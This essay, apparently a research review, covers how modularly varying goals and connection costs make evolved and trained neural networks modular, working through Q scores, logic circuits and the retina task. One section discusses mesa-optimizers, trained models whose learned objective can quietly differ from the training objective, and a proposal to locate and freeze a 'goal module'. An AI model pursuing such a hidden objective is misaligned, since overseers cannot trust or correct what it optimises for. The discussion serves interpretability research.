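# Modularly varying goals and connection costs as causes of modularity in evolved and trained networks

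## What counts as a module, and why would anyone want training to produce one?

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts, or modules, that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. Biologists study it in metabolism, gene regulation and brains, and machine learning researchers study it in artificial neural networks, where a module is a group of units. Small evolved networks usually solve tasks made of separable parts without having separable parts themselves. Researchers have proposed two pressures that might make networks more modular. One is modularly varying goals (MVG), a training regime that switches between goals built from the same subgoals in different combinations. The other is a connection cost, a penalty on the number, length or strength of a network's connections.

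### Networks and the two ways of finding one

A neural network consists of nodes and weighted connections that carry numbers between them. Activity in one node raises the next node's output if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative, and the size of the weight sets how strong the effect is. Each node sums its weighted inputs, adds its own threshold and passes the total through a fixed curve to get its output. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) used small networks of this kind, in which weights could only be -2, -1, 1 or 2 and each layer of nodes fed only the next. Large modern networks follow the same plan but have far more weights, with finely graded values.

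An evolutionary algorithm is one way to find weights that let a network do its task. It starts with a population of random networks and scores each one on the task. It then copies the better ones, makes small random changes (mutations) to the copies, and repeats. Clune and colleagues kept a population of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. Each new copy had a 20 per cent chance of gaining a connection and a 20 per cent chance of losing one, and on average about two of its weights were selected for mutation.

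Gradient descent works on a single network. It measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this, often millions of times. Nearly all of today's large AI models are trained with some version of this procedure. One difference from evolution matters a good deal for the study of modules. A mutation can delete a connection outright, so an evolved network has a definite wiring diagram. Plain gradient descent seldom makes a weight exactly zero, so whether two nodes are connected becomes a matter of degree.

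### Wiring and division of labour

Structural modularity is modularity in a network's wiring, and researchers can measure it from the connections or weights alone. Functional modularity is a division of labour in which separate parts of the network do separate parts of the task. To establish it, researchers have to find out what the parts do, and the most convincing way is to damage them. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse.

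A network can have modular wiring without having modular function. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, took two densely wired sub-networks of 100 neurons each and gave each one its own image of a handwritten digit. The whole network had to return one digit if the two were both odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each half could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other half a single bit, odd or even. They varied the number of cross-connections from one in each direction up to all 10,000, trained the networks by gradient descent, and measured specialisation in three ways. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible cross-connections were present. On the third it rose earlier, though not by much until the share fell to about 11 per cent. Networks with clearly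 divided wiring could therefore still have halves whose functions overlapped. The thresholds come from one hand-made task and may not carry over to others, but a single clear case is enough to show that modular wiring does not guarantee modular function.

The reverse inference also fails. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks (networks whose nodes feed back into one another over time) trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, most neurons contributed to both of two unrelated tasks, and knocking out sets of neurons chosen for their specialisation gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. They then removed directions in the neurons' joint activity instead of individual neurons. Removing one set of directions damaged mainly one task and removing another set damaged mainly the other, for a score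 of 0.37, or 0.47 with a more flexible choice of directions. The same methods gave scores of 0.59 to 0.73 in networks with visibly specialised neurons, so the separation is real but partial. A wiring diagram would not show it, because the same neurons take part in both tasks.

### Putting a number on the wiring

The usual measure of structural modularity is Q, which comes from Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Suppose somebody proposes a division of a network into modules. An obvious way to grade it is to count the share of connections that fall inside modules. But that share reaches 100 per cent if one puts every node into a single module, which reveals nothing. Newman and Girvan therefore subtracted the share one would expect if the connections fell at random while each node kept the number it has:

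Q = Σ ( l/L − (d/2L)² )

The sum runs over the modules. L is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number inside the module, and d is the module's degree sum, which is the number of connections at each of its nodes added together. A network's Q is the highest value that any division into modules gives.

Take two triangles joined by one edge. There are 7 edges, 3 of them inside each triangle. The nodes of each triangle have 2, 2 and 3 connections, so each degree sum is 7. With each triangle as a module,

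Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36.

In this division, 6/7 of the edges lie inside modules, compared with the half expected by chance. Other divisions score lower. For example, moving the node at one end of the bridge into the other triangle's module lowers Q to about 0.12. Rewiring the same six nodes into a ring with a single edge across the middle keeps each node's number of connections, but the best division of that network also scores only about 0.12.

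A score of 0.36 is near the low end of the range that Newman and Girvan found typical of networks with strong community structure, 0.3 to 0.7. But the maximum possible score depends on the number of modules. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) gives it as 1 − 1/k for k modules, so a division into two modules can't score above 0.5.

A more serious difficulty is that random networks can score well. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral considered 200 nodes with each pair connected at a probability of 0.02, or about four connections per node. A typical network like this can be divided into seven equal groups with about 36 connections inside each, compared with about 8 for an arbitrary division. That gives a Q of nearly 0.5 with no design or selection. This happens because a network can be divided in so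 many ways that some division will, by chance, have far more connections inside its groups than average.

The effect is strongest in sparse networks. Guimerà and colleagues estimated that the Q of a large random network falls as the average number of connections per node raised to the power −2/3. McDiarmid and Skerman report that mathematicians have since proved a slower decline, roughly as one over the square root of that average. When the average is one or less, Q approaches 1. A pressure that only reduces the number of connections will therefore tend to raise Q, so any experiment on connection costs needs careful interpretation.

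Normalised modularity, Qm, corrects for this:

Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Qrand is the average Q of comparable random networks, and Qmax is the Q of the most modular comparable network. Random networks therefore have a Qm of about 0, and the most modular network has a Qm of 1. The two triangles have a Q of only 5/14, but their Qm is 1 because no network of six nodes with the same number of connections at each node has a higher Q. The two scales are easy to confuse, but a Q of 0.36 in one experiment is not directly comparable to a Qm of 0.36 in another.

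Normalising Q doesn't fix its other weaknesses. The division with the highest Q can miss small modules in a large network, which is called the resolution limit. McDiarmid and Skerman's formula implies that if the two joined triangles were an unattached part of a network with 25 or more edges in total, the best division would group them as one module. Q also ignores what connections do, so it counts two connections whose effects always cancel, even though together they pass on no information.

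### The retina task and the puzzle

Most of the evolutionary experiments use one small test problem, the retina task. The network receives eight pixels, each on or off, in a left block of four and a right block of four. Certain patterns in each block count as an "object", and these patterns differ slightly between the two blocks. In the left AND right version, the network must output "true" only when both blocks contain an object. In left OR right, an object in either block is enough. There are only 256 possible inputs, so an experimenter can test a network on all of them.

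A person would solve this task by checking the left half, checking the right half, and combining the two answers. In a network built that way, switching from AND to OR would require changing only the last step. The task therefore has an obvious modular solution, so a success is easy to recognise. It also has many other solutions, and the layers and weights that Clune and colleagues allowed give about 10^90 possible networks.

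Evolution on a fixed goal does not find modular networks. When Clune and colleagues selected for performance alone on left AND right, the best networks from 50 separate runs had a median Q of 0.18 and gave the correct answer on about 98 per cent of inputs. They then split each network in two at the division with the highest Q. None of the 50 splits put the left pixels in one part and the right pixels in the other. A further search found networks with perfect performance at many different levels of modularity. This partly explains the result, because selection for performance alone does not favour a modular network over a less modular one that performs equally well.

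Organisms look modular. They have separate hearts and livers, and biologists can turn a fly's antennae into legs by altering particular genes, while the rest of the fly stays much the same. Clune and colleagues list metabolic pathways, gene regulation, protein interactions and animal brains among the biological networks with modular structure. The usual explanation is that modules improve evolvability, which is how quickly a population adapts when its goal changes, because it is easier to alter one part of a system when doing so doesn't disturb the others. But evolvability helps only over the long run, and natural selection acts on the organisms alive now, so something else may be needed for modules to arise in the first place. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, two systems biologists, reported in 2005 that changing goals could produce them. Apart from that result, attempts to evolve modular neural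 networks before Clune and colleagues tried a connection cost had failed unless the experimenters added learning during a network's lifetime or mutations strongly biased towards making modules.

### Why AI safety researchers took this up

The question reached AI safety largely through John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who wrote a post on the evolution of modularity based on a chapter of Alon's textbook on systems biology. Wentworth's summary was that modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment. He concluded more broadly that if the world comes in parts, then organisms, brains and trained AI systems should all tend towards similar internal parts, which a person familiar with the environment should be able to recognise. That would greatly help anyone trying to understand how a trained network works internally. His conclusion is a conjecture that relies heavily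 on a few experiments with very small circuits and networks.

A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme of part-time research projects, set out to examine the theory and apply it. They wanted to know whether a trained agent's goals sit in their own submodule and, if not, whether training could be arranged to put them there. One idea was to vary an agent's objective during training while the skills it needed stayed the same, in the hope that a distinct "goal module" would form. In their most ambitious sketch, developers would locate the goal inside a system still too weak to do harm, freeze those weights, and let the rest of the system grow more capable. The team said they highly doubted this would work and offered it to illustrate why the subject might matter.

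The worry behind the sketch is about mesa-optimizers, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches for actions that serve its own objective. Because training selects the model for its results, that objective may fit the training data well and still differ from the training objective.

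Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. If its objective occupied a part of the network that people could find and read, they could in principle tell which it had learned before it met a blue door. But a mesa-optimizer need not have such a part. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a subagent inside the network, because "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network when it runs a search. Its objective could be spread across most of the weights, leaving no submodule to find or freeze.

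## Do goals that change in a modular way produce modular networks?

Kashtan and Alon proposed that simulated evolution produces non-modular networks because experimenters keep the goal fixed. In nature, goals rarely stay the same. An animal has to eat, move and mate, and Kashtan suggested in his doctoral thesis that a changing environment calls for different combinations of these basic functions at different times. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon imitated this by switching a population back and forth between goals built from the same subgoals. For both logic circuits and the retina task, the resulting networks were more modular than networks that evolved toward a fixed goal.

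### The logic circuits

A logic circuit takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns a 0 or a 1. Kashtan and Alon built theirs from a single kind of component, the NAND gate, which has two inputs and returns 0 only when both are 1. With enough NAND gates, a circuit can compute any logical function. The goal was

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W),

where XOR returns 1 when its two inputs differ. The circuit therefore had to return 1 when X differed from Y and Z also differed from W, which is the case for 4 of the 16 possible inputs.

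With this goal fixed, 36 of 50 runs produced a perfect circuit in about 9,000 generations. The circuits had a normalised modularity (Qm) of about 0.12, only slightly above that of a random network.

In the other condition, Kashtan and Alon switched the goal between the AND and OR versions every 20 generations. The OR goal requires a 1 on 12 of the 16 inputs, and a circuit that is perfect for one goal is wrong on 8 of the 16 inputs for the other, which is no better than guessing. Despite this disruption, all 50 runs succeeded, in about 1,400 generations on average, and Qm rose to about 0.54. The fixed-goal average of 9,000 generations excludes the 14 runs that never succeeded, so comparing the averages understates the difference in speed.

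The circuits that evolved under changing goals are easy to read. Each has a module that computes X XOR Y, another that computes Z XOR W, and a third part that combines the two answers. The XOR modules have four gates each. The standard way to build XOR from four NAND gates is

A = NAND(X, Y), B = NAND(X, A), C = NAND(Y, A), P = NAND(B, C).

If X is 1 and Y is 0, A is 1, B is 0 and C is 1, so the module's output P is 1. If X and Y are both 1, A is 0, so B and C are both 1 and P is 0. If X and Y are both 0, B and C are again both 1, so P is also 0.

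That leaves three of the circuit's 11 gates for the combining part. Let Q be the output of the second XOR module. Three gates can compute P OR Q as follows:

D = NAND(P, P), E = NAND(Q, Q), output = NAND(D, E).

Moving one of D's inputs from P to Q and one of E's from Q to P makes both gates compute NAND(P, Q), so the output becomes P AND Q. These two changes turn a perfect solution to one goal into a perfect solution to the other, and leave the eight gates of the XOR modules as they were. In the evolved circuits, too, two connections changed each time the goal switched.

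Circuits that evolved toward the fixed goal typically had 10 gates and no such division. A circuit that only has to meet the AND goal can also be fully modular with 10 gates, four for each XOR and two for the AND, so modularity itself doesn't require an extra gate. The eleventh gate allows the circuit to switch between goals so easily.

### The retina networks

Kashtan and Alon repeated the comparison with neural networks on the retina task, switching the goal between "left AND right" and "left OR right". The population consisted of 600 networks, each with four layers and signals passing in one direction only. The algorithm let separate subpopulations, or "islands", evolve side by side. Every 10 generations, copies of the 50 best networks on each island replaced eliminated networks on the others.

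Qm was about 0.15 with a fixed goal and about 0.35 with varying goals. After the goal switched, networks that had evolved under varying goals recovered in about three generations. The increase in Qm is about half as large as in the logic circuits, and 0.35 is a good deal closer to a random network than to the most modular one possible. A later team also failed to reproduce the effect of changing goals, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact numbers.

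Kashtan's thesis says the evolved systems had a specific module for each subgoal and were somewhat suboptimal for any one goal but quick to adapt. In the logic circuits, one can check that each subgoal has its own module by following the wires, as above. For a neural network, a Qm of 0.35 is weaker evidence of this, because Qm measures only the wiring.

### What the controls rule out

Changing goals is not enough on its own to produce modular networks. Kashtan and Alon tested whether any change would do so, since frequent change might favour networks that are easy to alter, whatever the goals are. When they switched between random goals that had no subgoals in common, modules did not appear.

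This control does not show whether modularity arises because the goals share subgoals or because their solutions are close together. Two unrelated goals lack common subgoals, but their solutions are probably also far apart, so a circuit for one needs many changes to become a circuit for the other. The AND and OR goals share subgoals and have solutions two connections apart. Separating the two explanations would require pairs of goals with neighbouring solutions but no common subgoals. Kashtan and Alon described the effect in terms of distance. They thought that changing goals lead the population to a region where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that this region seems to consist of modular networks.

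Modules that form under changing goals need the changes to continue, at least when another selection pressure favours other designs. Kashtan and Alon tested whether modular circuits are stable once found by starting with one and holding its goal fixed. With a slight pressure for small size, the circuit lost its modularity within tens of generations.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) gave a reason for this decay in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, a mainly mathematical treatment of the effect. There are so many ways to add a connection between modules that one of them almost always improves fitness slightly. Each such change makes the network less modular, and a fixed goal does not penalize that. They also noted that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually score slightly better.

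If a population had merely memorised two circuits and could evolve quickly from one to the other, its modules would be of no use for a third goal. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested this with logic circuits and simulated RNA molecules. Populations that had evolved under varying goals adapted rapidly to new combinations of the same subgoals, which is good evidence that they had acquired something more general than memorised answers.

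### What counts as a modular change?

Interpreting the control with random goals requires a clear distinction between modular and non-modular changes of goal. The AI Safety Camp team complained in *Introduction*, a 2022 post about their project, that the papers on modularly varying goals (MVG) never defined what makes a change of goal modular. That is a fair criticism of the 2005 experiments, but the 2009 paper gave a definition for its simplified systems, which turn a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. In those systems, a goal is modular if the inputs and outputs can be divided into groups so that the outputs in each group depend only on that group's inputs.

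The logic goals of 2005 do not meet this definition, because each has a single output that depends on all four inputs. What they share is a pair of intermediate results, X XOR Y and Z XOR W, and a circuit can get the right answer without ever computing either. The formula makes these subgoals look natural, but one can write the same AND goal as

[(X OR Y) AND (Z OR W)] AND NOT [(X AND Y) OR (Z AND W)].

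This formula also has two parts that a final step combines, but each part mixes inputs from both pairs. If the goal never changes, nothing in particular favors one formula over the other. The two XORs are favored only when the goal alternates with the OR version, because they are the part that stays useful across the switch.

So the modules that formed match subgoals that Kashtan and Alon built into the set of goals. The theory predicts this, and it is still striking because the networks weren't scored on modularity. But using the method deliberately requires choosing goals whose common parts are the modules you want. That is easy for a formula with four inputs and could be very hard for a task whose parts nobody has identified.

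### How much faster do varying goals make evolution?

The speed of the 2005 runs was a surprise in itself, and Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, made it the subject of a second study. They started populations from random and counted the generations needed to reach a perfect solution. If T_FG is the median time with a fixed goal and T_MVG is the median time with modularly varying goals, the speed-up is

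S = T_FG / T_MVG.

A speed-up of 10 means the population reached the goal in a tenth of the generations. Across this study and the earlier one, the group worked with logic circuits, neural networks and RNA. In the RNA simulations, a strand folds up and pairs with itself, and the goal is a particular folded shape.

The design was more informative than a simple comparison of fixed and varying goals, because Kashtan and colleagues also tried other ways of interrupting the pursuit of the target goal. These are the results for the hardest logic-circuit goals:

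| What alternated with the target goal | Speed-up over a fixed goal |
|---|---|
| Other goals built from the same subgoals | 95 ± 45 |
| A new random goal at each switch | 45 ± 20 |
| Periods with no selection at all | 2.5 ± 2 |
| The same random goal every time | below 1 |

Modularly varying goals sped up evolution the most. On average, a search that would have taken 95,000 generations with a fixed goal took about 1,000. Periods without selection, which let mutations build up freely, made little or no difference. Repeatedly returning to one random goal made evolution slower than it was with no interruption.

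The speed-up from new random goals is harder to explain by modularity. These goals share no planned subgoals with the target, yet they produced about half the speed-up of MVG, with overlapping margins of error. Evolutionary searches often get stuck on a network that no small change improves, even though much better networks exist, and an unfamiliar goal can dislodge the population. Kashtan and colleagues thought that modularly varying goals do this and also steer the population towards modular solutions. Random goals could plausibly do only the first. If so, a large speed-up is not evidence of modules, and some of the benefit of MVG on hard problems has nothing to do with modularity.

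The 2009 paper summarised the earlier work by saying that random varying goals usually confuse evolution and rarely speed it up. For the hardest logic circuits, that is true only when the random goal stays the same. Kashtan's thesis claims, more carefully, that the speed-up was consistent under modularly varying goals.

Harder goals gained more. As Kashtan and colleagues reported in 2009, the speed-up for logic circuits grew roughly as a power of the time needed with a fixed goal:

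S ∝ T_FG^0.7, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 in the exponent.

Since T_MVG is T_FG divided by S, it grows only as T_FG^0.3. If one goal takes 10 times as long as another to reach when it is fixed, it takes only about twice as long under modularly varying goals. But S is itself calculated from T_FG, so any random error in measuring T_FG will make the exponent relating S to T_FG look larger than it is. This matters less if the goals differ widely in difficulty. The pattern also may not continue beyond the small circuits tested.

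Later simulations by other groups suggest that a changing environment does not generally help populations adapt. Mozhayskiy and Tagkopoulos (2012), in *Guided evolution of in silico microbial populations in complex environments*, evolved simulated microbes through sequences of environments. Intermediate environments could speed up or slow down adaptation, depending on their complexity and their similarity to the final environment. Sequences of increasing complexity could speed it up. *The variability of evolvability* (2025) covers 105 experimental set-ups, in which populations evolved either in one environment or in two that alternated. Alternation raised the highest fitness that populations reached in some set-ups but not in others. Neither result contradicts Kashtan and colleagues, who claimed a reliable benefit only for goals with common subgoals. But both results make it less likely that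 varying a task without knowing its structure could produce that benefit.

### Limits on the wiring

Besides the changing goals, mild constraints on wiring influenced the networks in the 2005 experiments. Kashtan and Alon limited the number of gates in a circuit, and each NAND gate has exactly two inputs. In the retina networks, they limited the number of incoming connections per neuron. These are ordinary choices that keep a simulation manageable.

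This constraint made all of the circuits in the experiment sparse from the start, whether or not their goals changed. In a circuit with 11 gates and four inputs, each gate could in principle receive signals from the four inputs and the 10 other gates, including gates further along, because Kashtan and Alon allowed feedback. That makes 154 possible connections, of which the circuit can have at most 22, or one in seven.

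These limits can't explain the difference between fixed and varying goals, because they applied equally to both. They also don't inflate Qm, which corrects for sparseness. But they may have been necessary for the result. If a gate could take input from everywhere without penalty, a population under changing goals might have adapted in another way, such as keeping many connections between the two halves and adjusting their strengths. Testing this would require loosening the limits while the goals keep changing.

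The test with the modular circuit under a fixed goal suggests that limiting connections does not always favor modularity. Each NAND gate adds two connections, so the slight pressure for fewer gates in that test also favored fewer connections. The circuit still became less modular, even though a modular circuit with 10 gates would have met the AND goal just as well.

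## Does charging for connections produce modules when the goal stays fixed?

Clune and colleagues charged for connections directly, in networks that could gain or lose them one at a time. On the retina task, with the goal fixed at left AND right, the charge raised Q from 0.18 to 0.42, and in just over half of the runs the modules matched the two halves of the task. Kashtan and Alon's experiments had given some reason to expect that a connection cost would not be enough on its own, since a slight pressure for fewer gates did not stop their modular circuit from losing its modules. But that pressure could not favour a modular circuit over a non-modular one of the same size, because a circuit of 10 two-input gates has 20 connections whether or not it divides into parts.

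Santiago Ramón y Cajal, one of the founders of neuroscience, suggested in 1899 that modularity might be a side effect of selection for economical wiring. Connections take material to build and energy to maintain and use, and long ones delay signals. An animal with more economical wiring benefits immediately, so this explanation avoids the difficulty with evolvability, which helps only when the goal changes.

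### How the cost entered selection

Clune and colleagues compared networks selected for performance alone with networks selected for both high performance and low connection cost. They ran each treatment 50 times.

The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections. The eight pixels were fixed in a row, one unit apart, and the output also had a fixed position. Before calculating a network's cost, the program placed the nodes in between where they made this sum smallest, which put each node at the average position of the nodes it connected to.

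If we ignore its other connections, a node that reads two neighbouring pixels sits halfway between them, 0.5 units from each, so the two connections cost 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A node that reads the leftmost and rightmost pixels sits 3.5 units from each, so its two connections cost 24.5, 49 times as much. The connection cost is therefore highest for wiring that crosses from one side of the retina to the other.

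Clune and colleagues used an algorithm that keeps performance and connection cost as separate objectives. Subtracting the cost from the performance score would have required them to decide how much performance a unit of wiring was worth. In 75 per cent of comparisons between two networks, the algorithm used only performance. In the other 25 per cent it also used cost, and one network beat another only if it was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. They chose 25 per cent to make performance matter more than cost, but the results were similar for other values, including 100 per cent when the goal was fixed.

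### Results on the retina task

These are the main results, which describe the best-performing network from each run:

| Measure | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right pixels in different modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| One node that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
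| Median performance | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Median generations to adapt, AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt, OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues reported Q rather than Qm. The networks that evolved with a connection cost had fewer connections, which tends to raise Q by itself, so the increase in Q is less informative than it looks.

The comparison of left and right pixels is better evidence. A random split with four pixels in each part would separate them by side only one time in 35. The test for nodes that solve each half is stricter, because one node must give the correct answer for the left block on every input and another must do the same for the right. Neither test depends on how high Q is. But even on a task designed to have two parts, 44 per cent of the runs with a cost did not separate the pixels by side.

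Adding the connection cost also improved the networks' performance, and the medians understate the difference. To collect 50 networks with perfect performance on left AND right, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs with the cost and 320 without it. They suggested that the cost helped because evolution had fewer connections to tune, and because a mutation in a modular network does less damage when its effects stay within one part.

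To measure evolvability, they took 50 perfect networks from each treatment, switched the goal, and ran evolution 50 times from each network, starting with 1,000 copies of it. The networks that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of three generations to go from AND to OR. Kashtan and Alon's retina networks recovered from a switch about as fast, but they had evolved under changing goals instead of a fixed one.

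It's less clear that modularity caused the faster adaptation. The connection cost still applied after the switch to networks that had evolved with it, so the test compares the whole treatments, not just the networks they produced. The networks evolved with the cost were also sparser, and having fewer connections to adjust could speed up adaptation by itself.

### Why the cheapest perfect networks are modular

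Clune and colleagues mapped the space of possible networks by connection cost and modularity. They first tried random sampling, but none of the more than two billion networks they sampled performed well. They then wrote a search algorithm that rewarded networks for performing well and for having a combination of cost and modularity unlike those already found. The map shows the best network found at each combination across 30 runs.

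Perfect networks appeared throughout the map, including many that were high-cost and not modular. Below a cost of about 125, however, perfect networks with lower costs were more modular, and those with the lowest costs were highly modular. The connection cost moved populations into this low-cost, highly modular region. Populations without it mostly stayed among high-cost networks with low modularity.

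The structure of the task helps explain this. A network needs no information from the right block to decide whether the left block contains an object. It can still have connections between the two sides and answer perfectly if their effects cancel out or later nodes correct for them. But each of these unnecessary connections adds to the connection cost. Removing as many as possible leaves two separate detectors and a few connections that combine their answers.

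Clune and colleagues also found that networks with lower connection costs tended to be more modular even among random networks that did not solve the task.

Selection for low cost was necessary. When Clune and colleagues instead made mutations that removed connections 10 times as likely as mutations that added them, the networks did not end up with fewer connections or with modules. To check whether any second objective would work, they also replaced the cost with a random number, which did not raise modularity or performance as the cost had.

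### Does the layout build the modules in?

When the connection cost depends on length, the experimenter may have created the modules by choosing the layout. The four left pixels sit next to each other, so short connections will tend to link them.

An earlier experiment had faced the same objection. Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, simulated learning systems with a bias towards short connections and found that these systems tended to break tasks into subtasks. One task was the "what and where" task, in which a network sees one of nine patterns in one of nine positions on a grid and has to report both. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, objected that Jacobs and Jordan seemed to get modules only because they had fixed the units by hand in positions that favoured modules.

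Clune and colleagues ran two experiments that show the layout can't account for the rise in Q. In the first, they shuffled the positions of the pixels at the start of each run, so that pixels from the same block were no longer neighbours. The median Q was 0.35, still far above the 0.18 without a cost, and median performance was still 1.0. In the second, they based the cost on the number of connections instead of their length, which makes positions irrelevant. Modularity and performance were again significantly higher than under selection for performance alone.

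Clune and colleagues also described the older result as contested because it had not been replicated with other learning algorithms. They cited Bullinaria's *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (2001), but the networks in that paper had no connection lengths, so it did not test a bias towards short connections. Bullinaria used evolution to choose the architecture of networks that then learned the what and where task by gradient descent, and asked whether the fastest learners would have separate hidden units (units between the inputs and outputs) for each half of the task.

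Whether modules evolved depended on the error measure used in training. Networks with 18 hidden units evolved separate modules when trained with squared error, but when trained with cross-entropy, another standard measure, they evolved to share their hidden units between the two tasks and learned faster. When Bullinaria doubled the number of hidden units, the squared-error networks only sometimes evolved modules, while the cross-entropy networks still shared their units.

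Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, later explained the difference. If an output unit gives o when the target is t, the correction to a weight is proportional to

(t − o) × o(1 − o) for squared error, and
(t − o) for cross-entropy.

Suppose the output is 0.99 and should be 0. The factor o(1 − o) is then about 0.01, so squared error gives a correction about 100 times smaller than cross-entropy. When two tasks share hidden units, learning one can push outputs for the other to the wrong extreme, and training with squared error corrects those outputs very slowly. Separate modules prevent this interference. Training with cross-entropy corrects the outputs quickly, and the networks can benefit from the extra connections that sharing allows.

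So Bullinaria's result was a challenge to the view that modules arise because they make learning easier, and had little bearing on connection costs. His later experiments support the case for costs. He kept cross-entropy, or let evolution choose the error measure (it chose cross-entropy), and limited the networks to a fraction f of their possible connections. There are two ways to meet such a limit: the network can delete connections at random, or it can dedicate some hidden units to one task. The two tasks have nine outputs each, so if a network with N hidden units uses only dedication, the number it still shares is

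N_shared = (2f − 1)N.

All the units are shared at f = 1, half of them at f = 0.75, and none at f = 0.5. The evolved networks, which had 72 hidden units, followed this pattern closely. The number of shared units fell almost linearly as f decreased to 0.5, and stayed near zero below that.

Bullinaria also tried other pairs of tasks in *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*. Modules evolved for every pair when connections were limited, and for some pairs even without a limit. This is useful support from a different kind of network, with weights set by gradient descent. But it does not show that scarce connections reveal how a task divides, because Bullinaria's architectures could divide only between the two sets of outputs, so any modules that evolved had to match the tasks.

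### How much of the modularity comes from the task?

Clune and colleagues used less constrained networks and tested them on tasks that divide more cleanly than the retina task and on one that does not divide at all.

Two of the tasks consisted of XOR problems. In one, a network with ten inputs had to compute five separate XORs, each with its own output. In the other, a network had eight inputs and two outputs, each of which required nested XORs. The networks formed a separate module for each problem in nearly every run with a connection cost, and almost never without one. These tasks are easier to divide than the retina task because the answers never have to be combined, so a perfect network can consist of unconnected pieces. That may be why the networks separated the problems in nearly every run here but in only 56 per cent of runs on the retina task.

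In the task that does not divide, networks had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The answer depends on all eight pixels and stays the same if they change places, so the task does not favour grouping any particular pixels. Networks evolved with a connection cost still had a much higher Q than those selected for performance alone (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁸). Their Q was lower than on the ordinary retina task (p = 0.0011), so the structure of the task also affects Q.

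The modules in those networks can't correspond to parts of the task, because the task has no such parts. They may have been a by-product of sparse wiring, like the groups that appear in sparse random networks. Or counting some of the pixels in one place and the rest in another may have kept the connection cost low. The modules would then have done separate jobs, but the way the pixels were divided between them would have been arbitrary. Q does not distinguish these possibilities. In either case, finding modules in a network trained with a connection cost is not enough to conclude that its task has matching parts.

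Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019), in *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, similarly argued that connection costs encourage modules, but that it may not be obvious which module solves which part of a problem. They tried the more direct method of rewarding networks for being close to a division recommended by the user. This worked well on the retina task, where the division to recommend is obvious. On a robot locomotion task with no obvious best division, it did worse than rewarding the population for trying many different divisions.

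### Adding changing goals

Clune and colleagues also ran both treatments with modularly varying goals, which they switched at different rates. This directly compares the two pressures in the same networks on the same task.

Without a connection cost, changing goals raised modularity only if they changed fast enough. At the best rates, networks under changing goals became about as modular as networks with a connection cost and a fixed goal. When the goal changed too slowly, the effect weakened, and the connection cost produced significantly more modularity.

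How slowly the goal changes plausibly matters because a population that keeps the same goal for long enough evolves under a nearly fixed goal, and Kashtan and Alon saw modules decay under a fixed goal. A connection cost applies in every generation, so it still acts while the goal stays the same.

Networks with both changing goals and a connection cost were more modular than networks with a connection cost alone (p = 3 × 10⁻⁵). The difference was probably modest, since Clune and colleagues also wrote that networks with a cost, whether or not their goals changed, had modularity similar to the highest levels that changing goals produced.

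Using changing goals requires a set of goals with common parts and a suitable rate of switching between them. A connection cost requires neither, but it doesn't let the experimenter choose where the modules form. Clune and colleagues noted that it is unclear how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they do so often enough to matter. They suggested that connection costs might create some modularity first, which selection for evolvability could then increase. Their experiments are consistent with this but did not test whether modules arose this way in nature.

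### Forgetting and hierarchy

If modules confine the effects of a change, they should also help a network that keeps learning. Learning a new skill changes the network's weights, and the network may lose an old skill that depends on the same weights. Di Ferdinando and colleagues described this interference as the main problem that modules solve. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills without Forgetting Old Skills*, by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), applied the connection cost to this problem. In a later review, Ellefsen and colleagues cited the paper as evidence that the cost improves performance on tasks that require a network to learn and retain several skills.

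Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, asked whether the connection cost also produces hierarchy, meaning modules made up of smaller modules. Their main task had three levels. A network received eight bits, which can be grouped into four pairs. The natural solution takes the AND of each pair, then the XOR of the first two results and the XOR of the last two, then the AND of those two values. For the input 00 11 01 11, the first step gives 0, 1, 0, 1, the second gives 1, 1, and the answer is 1. As on the retina task, only the final answer counted towards a network's score.

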